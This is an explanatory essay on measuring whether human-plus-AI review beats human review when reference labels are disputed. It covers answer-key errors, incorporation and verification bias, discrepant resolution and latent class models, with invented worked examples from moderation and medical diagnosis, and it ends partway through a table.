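# Measuring whether human plus AI review beats human review when the right answer is disputed

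## What is compared, and why the right answer is disputed

In human-AI review, people and an AI system judge the same stream of cases, such as posts that may break a platform's rules, mammograms that may show a tumour, statements that may be false, or travellers who may be under 18. Organisations that adopt it usually say that people and AI together decide better than people did alone. Testing this claim requires a fair comparison between ways of reviewing and a right answer to score each of them against, but in much of this work the right answer is uncertain.

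Moderators can disagree about whether a post breaks a rule. In May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a Facebook video of a politician telling parliament that the country would not heal until public officials, including the military, were "hanged". The Oversight Board, which reviews contested moderation decisions at Facebook's owner, Meta, describes the case in its ruling *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times between June and September. One of the two moderators who reviewed it found no violation, and the other found that it broke the rule against inciting violence. Meta's policy experts then decided that the post could stay, and the Board agreed because the threat was figurative and a news outlet was reporting it.

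Suppose another moderator opens the same post, sees beside the video an AI verdict that it breaks the rule, and takes it down. Judged by the Board's ruling, the verdict led her to the wrong decision. But she did not have the ruling, and two colleagues had already disagreed about the post. The exception the Board relied on, for posts that raise awareness of a threat, appeared only in Meta's internal guidelines when the outlet posted the video. The Board also applied a version of the rule that took effect almost seven months after the video was posted.

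To show that verdicts help, researchers need many posts and comparable moderators, only some of whom see the verdicts. The AI has to be wrong on some of the posts, and whoever sets the right answers should not have seen its output. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports an experiment with many of these features, on people reporting illegal content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Each participant went through a feed of 12 posts, and a control group did so without AI help. In the assisted groups, the help was correct on one illegal post and deliberately wrong on another, where it pointed to a plausible but mistaken category, an overbroad one or a legally irrelevant one. Researchers can use the control group to measure what the AI added, and the deliberate errors to see how people respond when the help is wrong.

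### Four ways to review a case

In human-alone review, people decide without seeing any AI output. Showing that a system improves on people requires this baseline, but companies do not always use it. Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to move to "AI-first enforcement" only where a new system has consistently beaten its existing systems in tests. Those existing systems mix software with human reviewers, so a new system could pass the tests without anyone learning how it compares with people working alone.

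In AI-alone review, the system makes the decision, while in assisted review, a person decides after seeing AI output, such as a label, a score or a piece of evidence. The UK Home Office's *Facial age estimation using AI to support initial age decisions* describes a form of assisted review in which software estimates a new arrival's age from their face, and an immigration officer considers the estimate alongside other information when deciding whether to treat that person as a child.

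In routed review, the AI decides some cases and people decide the rest, usually those on which the AI is unsure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes language models taking posts out of the human review queue when they are highly confident that the posts break no rule. Routing changes which cases reviewers see, so comparing their accuracy before and after can be misleading. If the AI clears 700 easy posts out of 1,000, the reviewers' accuracy on the remaining 300 will probably be lower than it used to be on all 1,000, even though they are no worse at the job. A fair comparison scores every case, including those that no person reviewed.

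The common phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish between these arrangements. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026), a review of research on content moderation, found that disciplines vary considerably in how they define and implement it. Which arrangement platforms should prefer is still an open question. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board invited comments on how moderation by large language models compares with the existing mix of classifiers and human reviewers, and on how to route cases to people.

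### Better than people, or better than both

"Human plus AI does better" can mean two things. Augmentation means the team does better than humans alone. Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, means the team does better than both humans alone and the AI alone.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines the second idea formally. For a set of cases, each with a true answer, it compares the errors of the human (L_H), the AI (L_AI) and the team (L_HAI). The team achieves augmentation if L_HAI < L_H, and complementarity if L_HAI is smaller than both L_H and L_AI. All three errors are measured against the same true answers, so they are all doubtful if the answer key is doubtful.

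A team can easily achieve augmentation without achieving complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%. People who saw the AI's prediction were right 69% of the time, which was 14 points better than people alone but four points worse than the AI alone. The same researchers ran the same design on pictures of birds, with an equally accurate AI. People alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%, which is complementarity. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that, across 420 papers on generative AI, the average result is more like the hotel reviews than the birds.

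Some arithmetic shows why the team scored four points lower than the AI alone. Assume that people's errors on hotel reviews are independent of the AI's, and that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with them. Out of 100 reviews, both are then right on about 40 and both wrong on about 12. They disagree on the other 48, where the AI is right on 33 and the person on 15. To score 69, the team must have picked the right answer in 29 of those 48 disagreements. People would have got 15 right by ignoring the AI and 33 by always copying it. So complementarity depends on how well people choose whom to believe when they and the AI disagree. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are weak at a task are also weak at that choice, which would explain why the bird-watchers gained and the review-readers did not.

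Which of the two claims matters depends on whether the organisation could let the AI decide by itself. If law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide, AI-alone review is not an option, and augmentation is the useful test. If the AI could decide by itself, evidence of augmentation is still useful, but it does not justify keeping the human, at least on the measure that the researchers used. It does not show whether the human and AI together do better than the AI alone.

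### Four kinds of disputed answer

A reference label is the answer that evaluators treat as correct when they score reviewers, and a set of these labels is an answer key. A label is contested when competent judges dispute it or when no available evidence can settle it. Labels are contested for different reasons, and what evaluators usually use in place of the truth depends on the reason.

A person's age is a fact, but sometimes nobody can look it up. In *The operation of the National Age Assessment Board*, the Home Office accepts that without valid documents no technique or combination of techniques can establish a child's precise age. The same applies to "Merton-compliant" assessments by social workers, named after an English court case. Unaccompanied children who seek asylum must still have a date of birth before they can use services for minors, so they need what the Interim Age Estimation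 Science Advisory Committee's *Biological evaluation methods* (2023) calls a "known, or assigned, age". Social Work Today's *No method of assessment can predict age with precision, report says* (2023) quotes the committee's advice that biological tests should address whether the claimed age is "possible", and should not be used to determine how old someone is.

Two substitutes are common here. One is to use the age that an authority eventually assigns, but that is a decision and may be wrong. The other is to test on different people, whose ages are on record. NIST, the US standards agency, tests age-estimation software on more than six million visa photographs and on large sets of border and application photographs, all with ages recorded to the day. These labels are good, but they belong to people with identity documents. A small error on visa photographs does not establish that the error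 would also be small for a 17-year-old who has just crossed the sea without documents.

Whether a patient has cancer is also a matter of fact, but the answer may emerge only later or after further tests. The usual reference label combines biopsy results for patients whom doctors investigate with follow-up for the others, to see whether a cancer appears. Follow-up is slow, and many image collections have none, in which case researchers use a panel's judgment instead. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists independently marked for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart. The researchers score three other radiologists and several AI models against the panel's majority vote. That vote records what most of the panel saw, so if a shadow misled most of them, the label is wrong and a reader who judged the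 shadow correctly is marked wrong. Elangovan and colleagues point out that bringing in another expert to break a tie does not remove the problem, because a different expert might have broken it the other way.

Whether a post violates a policy is a different sort of question, because no later test can reveal the answer. The answer is a judgement under a written rule, and the rule's owners have the last word. Platforms therefore use their own experts as the reference. Meta compares its AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. At the image-sharing platform Pinterest, trained specialists label and adjudicate a "golden set" of posts, and the company scores both its ordinary reviewers and its language models against it (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*). Pinterest also uses a cheaper reference, the majority vote of three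 human reviewers (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

An expert can settle what the company will treat as a violation, but that doesn't make a vague rule precise. *Venire* (2024), a study of volunteer moderators in online communities, cites findings that moderators disagree with one another at "modest, but concerning rates", and adds that a single moderator usually makes the decision, so the disagreement never surfaces. When Pinterest's specialists review posts that the AI wrongly flagged, they typically find borderline material. Dobi and colleagues count these as errors because the metric has to follow the written policy, but "error" is a strong word for some of them. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of AI models on moderation cases, can label a case "decidable" or "underdetermined", depending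 on whether the rules lead to a single outcome. Most answer keys have no such option and must classify every post as either a violation or not.

Fact-checking adds claims on which informed people disagree because the evidence conflicts. It is easy to check whether a minister said a certain sentence on a certain day, but the answer to whether the minister's tax cut created jobs may depend on which study one trusts, and no rule owner can settle the question. The common reference label is the verdict of professional fact-checkers. An alternative is the judgement of a crowd, as in Community Notes, where users of a platform write notes on misleading posts and other users rate them. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) follows this model. In its first experiment, 893 people wrote notes and received feedback on them, and in its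 second, 1,354 people rated the original and revised notes. Such ratings measure whether readers find a note good, but a well-written and persuasive note can still be mistaken.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Once each post has a reference label, scoring only requires counting. The invented figures below are for 1,000 posts, 100 of which violate a policy according to those labels.

| | Human-alone review | Assisted review |
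|---|---|---|
| Violating posts taken down (true positives) | 60 | 80 |
| Violating posts left up (false negatives) | 40 | 20 |
| Permitted posts taken down (false positives) | 45 | 90 |
| Permitted posts left up (true negatives) | 855 | 810 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the key. It is 91.5% for the humans alone and 89% with assistance, so by this measure the AI made review worse. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of violating posts that reviewers catch, and it rises from 60% to 80%. Specificity is the share of permitted posts that they leave alone, and it falls from 95% to 90%.

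F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of removed posts that were violations). It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives. In the table it rises slightly, from 0.585 to 0.593. F1 ignores true negatives, so reviewers do not raise it by correctly leaving up the many posts that were never in doubt.

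Whether the table shows that the AI helped depends on how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed threat. Evaluators who pick the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the system look good. Accuracy is especially misleading when violations are rare. In this example, a moderator who removed nothing would be 90% accurate, more accurate than the assisted team. Rarity also makes small error rates matter more. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one view in a thousand is of violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all detections false.

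Agreement between reviewers is a separate quantity, although reports sometimes present it as if it were accuracy. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two moderators agree on 90% of posts, and each passes nine posts in ten. They would agree on 82% by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.44. Pinterest tracks both kappa and correctness because one can be high while the other is low. Tian and colleagues note that high agreement with low correctness means the reviewers are all making the same mistake.

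### Following the AI's advice

Reviewers who see AI output often change their answer to match it. This is called deference, whether or not the AI is right, and it is not in itself an error. In the hotel-review experiment, people would have done better by deferring every time, and Vaccaro and colleagues list relying too little on AI as a failure alongside relying on it too much. Automation bias is the narrower fault of following automated advice more than its reliability and the other evidence warrant. An example is a moderator who removes the Pakistani post because the AI labelled it "violates", although the caption shows that a news outlet is reporting a speech. To tell automation bias from sensible deference, an evaluator must know how often the AI is right and which cases it gets wrong, and both come from the answer key. Where the label is contested, the same change of mind can count as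 a correction under one key and a mistake under another. If the person who set the label had also seen the AI's verdict, the key will tend to match the answers of moderators who deferred.

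## How errors in the answer key distort the comparison

If the mistakes in an answer key are unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes, the more accurate reviewers still tend to come out ahead, though by less than they should. But if the key and one group of reviewers tend to be wrong about the same cases, that group looks better than it is, and an AI system that makes decisions worse can appear to improve them.

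### Mistakes unrelated to the reviewer's

Suppose every case has a yes/no label, such as "violates" or "permitted". A moderator's true accuracy is a. The reference label is wrong at rate e, equally often on the cases she gets right and on those she gets wrong. Her answer matches the label in two situations. Both can be right, which happens on a share a(1 − e) of cases, or both can be wrong, which happens on a share (1 − a)e. Two wrong answers always match, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. So:

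measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a second moderator has true accuracy b, subtracting one score from the other gives:

measured difference = (a − b)(1 − 2e)

Errors in the answer key shrink the measured difference in accuracy, but the more accurate moderator still scores higher as long as the key is right more often than wrong. With a key that is wrong on 10% of cases, a moderator who is right 80% of the time scores 74%, and one who is right 85% of the time scores 78%, so a five-point gap becomes four points. A key that is wrong on 25% of cases halves the gap, and one that is wrong on 50% eliminates it, because everyone scores 50%.

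Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation, and Irwin Bross analysed this kind of misclassification in 1954. The main problem is that a real improvement becomes harder to tell from chance. To detect the five-point gap between two separate groups of decisions, an evaluator with a key that is wrong 10% of the time needs about twice as many decisions as one with a perfect key.

The chest X-rays that Elangovan and colleagues used are a likely example. One question was whether the image showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. When the five radiologists who set the key were unanimous, the three radiologists under test had an F1 of 0.98, more than 22 points ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. When the panel split three to two, the tested radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, below the models' score of about 0.76. Split images are probably also harder, so attenuation may not explain the whole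 change. But someone who looked only at the split images would conclude that the models were at least as good as the doctors.

The formula applies to accuracy, but errors in the key can lower measured sensitivity much more. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts violate a policy, and the key is wrong on 5% of the violating posts and 5% of the permitted ones. It correctly labels 95 violating posts but also labels 45 permitted posts as violations. A moderator who removes exactly the 100 real violations will seem to have caught 95 out of 140, a sensitivity of 68%. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a similar hypothetical case from medicine, in which a test with a true sensitivity of 98% has an apparent sensitivity of 67.1%.

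An evaluator who knows the key's error rate, e, can invert the formula to recover the true accuracy, which is (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a 2026 study of software that looks for strokes on head scans, similarly recalculates the software's sensitivity and specificity under a range of assumed error rates for the radiologists who set the labels. Like the formula, this correction assumes that the radiologists' errors are unrelated to the software's.

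### Mistakes that the key shares with the team

The comparison can come out backwards when one group's errors tend to fall on the same cases as the answer key's. Suppose the key is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. People working alone are right on 800, and their errors are independent of the key's. People working with AI are right on 780, but 90 of their 220 errors are on cases where the key is also wrong.

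| | Humans alone | Assisted team |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and key both right | 720 | 770 |
| Reviewer and key both wrong | 20 | 90 |
| Only the reviewer right | 80 | 10 |
| Only the key right | 180 | 130 |
| True accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Measured accuracy | 74% | 86% |

The AI has made decisions two points worse, and the evaluation records a gain of 12 points.

The effect is this large because every shared error counts twice. If the reviewer and the key are wrong about different cases, that makes two mismatches, but if they are wrong about the same case, it makes none. With r for the reviewer's error rate and s for the share of cases on which both are wrong:

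measured accuracy = 1 − r − e + 2s

The team makes 20 more errors than people alone, which reduces its matches with the answer key by 20. It also shares 70 more errors with the key, which adds 140 matches. Even 11 extra shared errors would have been enough to make the team appear more accurate than people alone.

The correction for independent errors makes this distortion worse. It gives the correct score of 80% for people alone but 95% for the team, which raises the false gain from 12 points to 15. Collecting more cases does not help either, because the error is systematic.

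Errors in the answer key distort the comparison most when they are correlated with one group's errors but not the other's. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, which compared two medical tests against an imperfect reference, the bias in the difference in sensitivity and specificity was often fairly small. It was strong only where one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other test's were not. This can easily happen when comparing human review with AI-assisted review. The AI may have drafted the reference labels, or the people who set them may have seen its verdicts. The AI may also have learned from labels that contain the same mistakes as the answer key, and then passed those mistakes on to reviewers who defer to it.

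One experiment shows how much the result can depend on the answer key, though it does not show that shared errors caused the difference. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without AI help. The AI was trained on labels from a public repository, and the researchers first scored the students against labels from the same repository. Against those labels, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%.

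A radiologist and two trainees then relabelled the images without seeing the old labels, the AI's output or the students' answers. They judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which in the main analysis could have been chance. Most of the original gain had come from the 23 doubtful images, where students matched the repository's label 7.7 points more often after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 2.5 points on the clear ones. The gain was also not statistically significant when the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the doubtful ones either all as healthy or all as diseased.

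This looks like the reversal in the table, but Baltay and colleagues reject the idea that the AI had learned the repository's mistakes. On the 28 images where the new panel disagreed with the repository, the AI matched the repository only 61% of the time, compared with 82% on the rest. The panel's answers are not clearly a better key, either. Its members agreed only slightly before they discussed the images, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full five-grade scale. The study therefore leaves open whether the AI helped, and scoring against the first key alone would not have revealed that uncertainty.

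Changing the answer key also changed which students seemed to trust the AI too much. On three of the clear images, the panel found disease that the AI had reported but the repository had not, so 101 decisions to agree with the AI changed from mistakes to correct answers. On two others, the panel found disease that both the AI and the repository had missed, so 51 decisions to agree with the AI became mistakes.

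### Incorporation bias and shared evidence

Medical researchers call the most direct link between a test and its answer key incorporation bias, which arises when the result under test helps to set the reference label. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein warned in 1978 that a test can look better than it is unless doctors interpret it and establish the diagnosis independently. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates the problem with an imaginary study of whether a hand X-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery. The surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so it partly determines the outcome it is meant to predict. The paper finds the same fault in three real studies of how well police officers recognise drug use, which used a roadside sobriety test both to test for impairment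 and to prove it.

The AI can also influence the answer key indirectly. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) against letting the new test's result determine which further checks a patient receives. A platform would make the same mistake if it sent a post to its senior experts only when the AI had flagged it, even if those experts never saw the flag.

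One remedy is to hide the AI's output from whoever sets the labels, but this can make the labels less accurate. The protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a trial of two ways to image the bowel, notes that an expert panel may give the scans under test too much weight if it sees them, but may lack the information to reach the right diagnosis if it doesn't. The panel could instead record an opinion before seeing the scans and revise it afterwards. The trial's designers considered this impractical at their scale, but in an AI evaluation it would show which labels the AI had changed.

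Hiding the AI's output from the labelers does not remove errors that come from shared evidence. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference label came either from a person reading the same image as the AI or from a source the study did not make clear. They found no study in which the AI's own output had entered the label, so the problem was not incorporation bias. But if a lesion does not show up in the image, the person and the AI are both likely to miss it, and the evaluation then counts their shared miss as a success.

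The effect can be large. In a study of human cadavers, people reading a single digital X-ray found 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed. One commercial AI platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% when measured against people's readings of the same images, but 47.9% when measured against separate readings of three-dimensional scans. Such misses show up only when the labels are based on evidence the AI did not have.

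### Checking only the disagreements

Because experts are expensive, a study may show them only the cases on which two reviewers disagree and treat the answers the reviewers agree on as correct. Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this discrepant resolution. Suppose a human and an AI each judge the same 1,000 cases separately, and a perfectly reliable expert settles their disagreements.

| | Cases | What the audit records |
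|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | Both right |
| Only the human right | 100 | Only the human right |
| Only the AI right | 120 | Only the AI right |
| Both wrong | 80 | Both right |

The human's true accuracy is 80% and the AI's is 82%, but the audit gives 88% and 90%. Both scores are eight points too high because the expert never saw the 80 cases where both made the same mistake.

The two-point difference is correct because a case on which both methods gave the same answer adds nothing to the difference between them, whatever the true answer is. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this fact to compare an old and a new version of an AI model while buying labels only where their answers differ. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares two AI systems that grade other models' answers, also relies on it. After people re-examined the disputed items, the paper presented the corrected accuracy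 figures as a sensitivity analysis, not as new measurements.

A claim about how many fewer errors the AI makes in percentage terms would still be wrong. The AI truly makes 180 errors to the human's 200, or 10% fewer, but the audit finds 100 and 120, or 17% fewer. The FDA similarly notes that even a reliable expert who sees only the cases where two tests disagree can say which test is right more often, but not how much more often in relative terms.

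FDA guidance gives an example in which a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, and the new test is right in eight of the nine disagreements. If researchers correct the older test's results in those eight cases and leave the 211 agreements alone, agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211. The new test finds 44 of the 51 patients who have the condition, a sensitivity of 86.3%, but its sensitivity calculated from the corrected results would be about 98%. The FDA adds that settling the disagreements with a coin flip would also have raised agreement, because changing results only where the tests disagree can never lower it.

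Deference inflates the scores from such an audit further. Suppose the human in the 1,000 cases now sees the AI's answers and copies them in half of the 220 disagreements, without being able to tell who is right. That corrects 60 of her errors and adds 50 new ones, so her true accuracy rises from 80% to 81%, but her audit score rises from 88% to 94%. The AI's audit score also rises, from 90% to 95%, although its answers haven't changed. If she copied the AI every time, the expert would have nothing to check, and both would score 100% with a true accuracy of 82%.

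The audit misses the harm because it counts unchecked cases as right. When the human gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, the case moves into the unchecked group and still counts as right. Her score rises by one case when she gives up a wrong answer for a right one, so deferring to the AI can raise her score in this audit but never lower it.

The expert may also be less neutral than the example assumes. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviews studies of a genetic test for stomach infections. When the new test and older methods disagreed, researchers used other tests based on the same genetic technique to decide which was right. These generally agreed with the new test where only it had found an infection, as might be expected from the shared technique, though they more often agreed with the older methods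 where only those had found one. An evaluator who uses another language model to settle disagreements between moderators and a language model runs a similar risk.

The solution is to check some of the agreed cases as well. In the example, an expert who examines a random quarter of the 780 agreed cases, or 195, should find about 20 on which both reviewers were wrong. Multiplying by four gives the missing 80. Hawkins and colleagues provide formulas for this method and apply them to an invented set of 3,000 samples. With 800 expert checks, they estimate a test's sensitivity as precisely as they could with 1,450 checks on samples chosen without regard to the earlier results. They also note that resolving only the disagreements can bring the scores closer to the truth than leaving them uncorrected, because it always raises the scores while a faulty key often lowers them, so the two errors can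 partly cancel out. Other researchers use latent class models to infer the true answers from patterns of agreement.

### When the decision determines the check

The checks in these examples depended on whether two reviewers agreed. Often, evaluators seek the true answer for only some cases, and the reviewer's decision affects which ones. This is selective verification, which medical researchers also call partial verification or work-up bias, and it is common in research on medical AI. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a 2026 review of tools for judging thyroid lumps, found that it was the most frequent source of bias, because tissue results generally existed only for lumps that surgeons had removed.

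An evaluation can understate the gain from AI assistance if experts check removed posts more often than posts left up. In the previous section's invented moderation example, people alone removed 60 of the 100 violating posts, and people with the AI removed 80. Suppose experts check every removed post but only a random tenth of the posts left up. They will find about four of the 40 violations that people alone missed, and about two of the 20 that the assisted reviewers missed. An evaluator who counts only the checked posts will calculate a sensitivity of 94% (60 out of 64) for people alone and 98% (80 out of 82) for assisted review, a gain of four points instead of the real 20.

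Specificity, by contrast, looks too low. It truly falls from 95% to 90%, but among the checked posts it falls from 66% to 47%, so a loss of five points looks like one of about 18. This happens because all wrongly removed posts reach the experts, while most correctly permitted ones do not. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same pattern for medical tests: when positive results are more likely to lead to verification, sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low. A platform that relied entirely on appeals against removals would learn nothing about the violations it had missed. It would see only that the share of justified removals had fallen from 57% to 47%, and it might abandon an AI that had halved the number of missed violations.

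Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a standard correction in 1983. If experts have checked a random tenth of the posts left up, each checked post counts as ten. This works only if the choice of which posts to check did not depend on the true answer in some hidden way. *Pay Only for Disagreement* gives the example of checking a case because a user complained about it, which makes the estimate invalid.

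The correction also depends heavily on a few cases. The experts in the example should find two missed violations under assisted review, which gives the true sensitivity of 80%. If by chance they find one, the corrected sensitivity is 89%, and if they find three, it is 73%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated a screening study with the same weakness. When they varied the number of missed cases in one simulated data set from zero to four, the corrected results ranged from 0.550 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

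In differential verification, evaluators check every case, but the method depends on the reviewer's decision. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes an example from breast cancer diagnosis. If initial tests suggested cancer, doctors examined a tissue sample. Otherwise, they relied on later images of the breast. If a patient in such a system had a slow-growing tumour, a doctor who suspected cancer would order a biopsy, which would confirm it. A doctor who saw nothing wrong would send the same patient home, and if the tumour grew too slowly to appear during follow-up, his decision would also be recorded as correct.

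Counting only the missed cancers that appear during follow-up can understate how much an AI helps. Suppose doctors alone find 70 of 100 cancers and doctors with AI find 80, but only half of the missed cancers appear during follow-up. The recorded detection rates will then be 82% (70 of 85) for doctors alone and 89% (80 of 90) for doctors with AI, so a gain of ten percentage points shrinks to about six and a half. Other methods of checking can overstate the gain.

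### When the key hides a real benefit

Shared errors can also make a helpful AI look harmful. Suppose a platform builds its answer key from the majority votes of ordinary moderators, who all misunderstand one rule in the same way. The key is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. Moderators working alone are right on 800 cases, but they share 90 of the key's errors, so they score 88% against the key. When an AI explains the rule correctly, the assisted moderators are right on 850 cases, and their errors are independent of the key's, so they score 78%. The measured score falls by ten points even though actual accuracy rises by five.

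Something similar could happen with the dental X-rays. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite evidence that some of the disease human readers miss leaves traces in the image. An AI trained on three-dimensional scans might learn to find them. A dentist who accepted its correct warnings would then score lower against an answer key based on what other dentists saw in the same X-ray.

The table gives the size of each distortion in the invented examples. The figures are percentage points of accuracy unless it says otherwise.

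| How the evaluator obtained the labels | True effect of the AI | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Key wrong on 10% of cases, independently of the reviewers | +5 | +4 |
| Key shares the assisted team's errors, as it can under incorporation bias | −2 | +12 |
| Key shares the errors of people working alone | +5 | −10 |
| Expert checks only disagreements with the AI, and reviewers copy it in half of them | +1 | +6 |
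| Experts check all removed posts and a tenth of the others, with no correction | +20 sensitivity, −5 specificity | +4 sensitivity, −18 specificity |
| Biopsy for suspected cancers, and follow-up that reveals half of the missed ones | +10 sensitivity | +6.5 sensitivity |

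## Scoring reviewers without a trusted answer key

An evaluator who doubts the answer key can build a better one or try to score reviewers without a key. Both approaches require assumptions about how people make mistakes or what later events will reveal. Some of these assumptions no longer hold once a reviewer has seen the AI's answer.

### Inferring the answers from agreement

Suppose three moderators separately judge the same 1,000 posts, and nobody knows which posts break the rule. If two of them are careful and the third is careless, the careful two will agree with each other more often than either agrees with the third. So patterns of agreement contain information about accuracy. Latent class models use this information by treating the true answer as a hidden ("latent") category and estimating the error rates that would make the observed votes most probable.

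Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard version for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may never be available. Applied to moderation, it works like this:

1. Guess each post's probability of being a violation. The share of moderators who flagged it will do.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate how common violations are and how often each moderator errs. A moderator's sensitivity, for example, is the sum of the probabilities for the posts she flagged, divided by the sum for all posts.
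3. Use the error rates to calculate a new probability for each post.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. If π is the share of posts that violate the policy, V is the probability of a given set of votes on a violating post, and W is the probability of the same votes on a permitted post, then:

probability of a violation = πV / (πV + (1 − π)W)

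Suppose 10% of posts are violations. One careful moderator catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted posts, while two careless ones each catch 60% and wrongly flag 20%. Both careless moderators flag a post that the careful one passes. The probability of these three votes is V = 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if the post is a violation and W = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.038 if it is permitted. Given the 10% base rate, the probability that the post is a violation is 9.5%, but a majority vote would label it a violation.

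Not every moderator has to judge every post. The documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, shows how to fit the same model to incomplete data by multiplying only the probabilities of the votes that were cast. Dawid and Skene call their algorithm "slow but sure", although a poor first guess can lead it to the wrong error rates.

Multiplying the moderators' probabilities together is valid only under conditional independence, which means that, given the true answer, one moderator's error doesn't change the probability that another errs. This is a strong assumption even when nobody uses AI. If a post contains sarcasm that most people miss, several moderators will probably misjudge it in the same way, and their agreement will raise the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. For the same reason, if nearly all moderators misread a rule in the same way, the hidden category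 that best explains their votes will be the misreading.

### Two tests in two populations

Decisions from only two reviewers on one stream of posts don't contain enough information to estimate the reviewers' error rates. A post can be flagged by both reviewers, only the first, only the second, or neither. The shares of posts in these four groups add up to 100%, so only three of the shares are independent. But there are five unknowns: each reviewer's false positive rate and false negative rate, and the share of posts that are violating.

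Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that adding a second population can solve this problem. If violations are more common in one stream than in the other, and each reviewer has the same error rates in both, the two streams supply six independent numbers. There are also six unknowns: the four error rates and the share of violations in each stream. In a stream where a share θ of the posts are violations, for example:

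share that both flag = θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

Here α₁ and α₂ are the two reviewers' false positive rates, and β₁ and β₂ are their false negative rates.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used results for 555 people in a school district in the southern US and 1,322 people from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. Without a reference label for anyone, they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease. They also estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine missed 3.1%. In 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, Mantoux had missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%.

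The equations always have a second solution, which swaps the sick and the healthy and makes each test wrong as often as it was right in the first. An evaluator has to rule out this second solution by assuming that at least one test is better than chance. There are as many unknowns as independent numbers in the data, so no data are left over to test the assumptions.

Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with "unrelated bases, e.g. X-ray versus blood test". The assumption is less reasonable for a moderator and an AI that read the same post. A platform could use user-reported posts as one stream and a random sample of posts as the other, since violations are probably more common among reported posts. But reported posts may also be harder to judge, in which case the error rates would differ between the streams.

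### When the reviewer has seen the AI's answer

Conditional independence fails in assisted review. If a moderator sometimes copies the AI, she repeats some of its errors, and the scoring model counts those shared errors as evidence that both are accurate.

Suppose a moderator and an AI are each right on 80% of violating posts and 80% of permitted ones, and their errors are independent. They judge two streams of 1,000 posts each, with 500 violations in stream A and 100 in stream B. The moderator then starts seeing the AI's answers and copies them in half of the disagreements, without being able to tell who is right. She gives up as many right answers as wrong ones, so her accuracy stays at 80%.

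| | Moderator works alone | Moderator sees the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stream A: both flag / one flags / neither flags | 340 / 320 / 340 | 420 / 160 / 420 |
| Stream B: both flag / one flags / neither flags | 100 / 320 / 580 | 180 / 160 / 660 |
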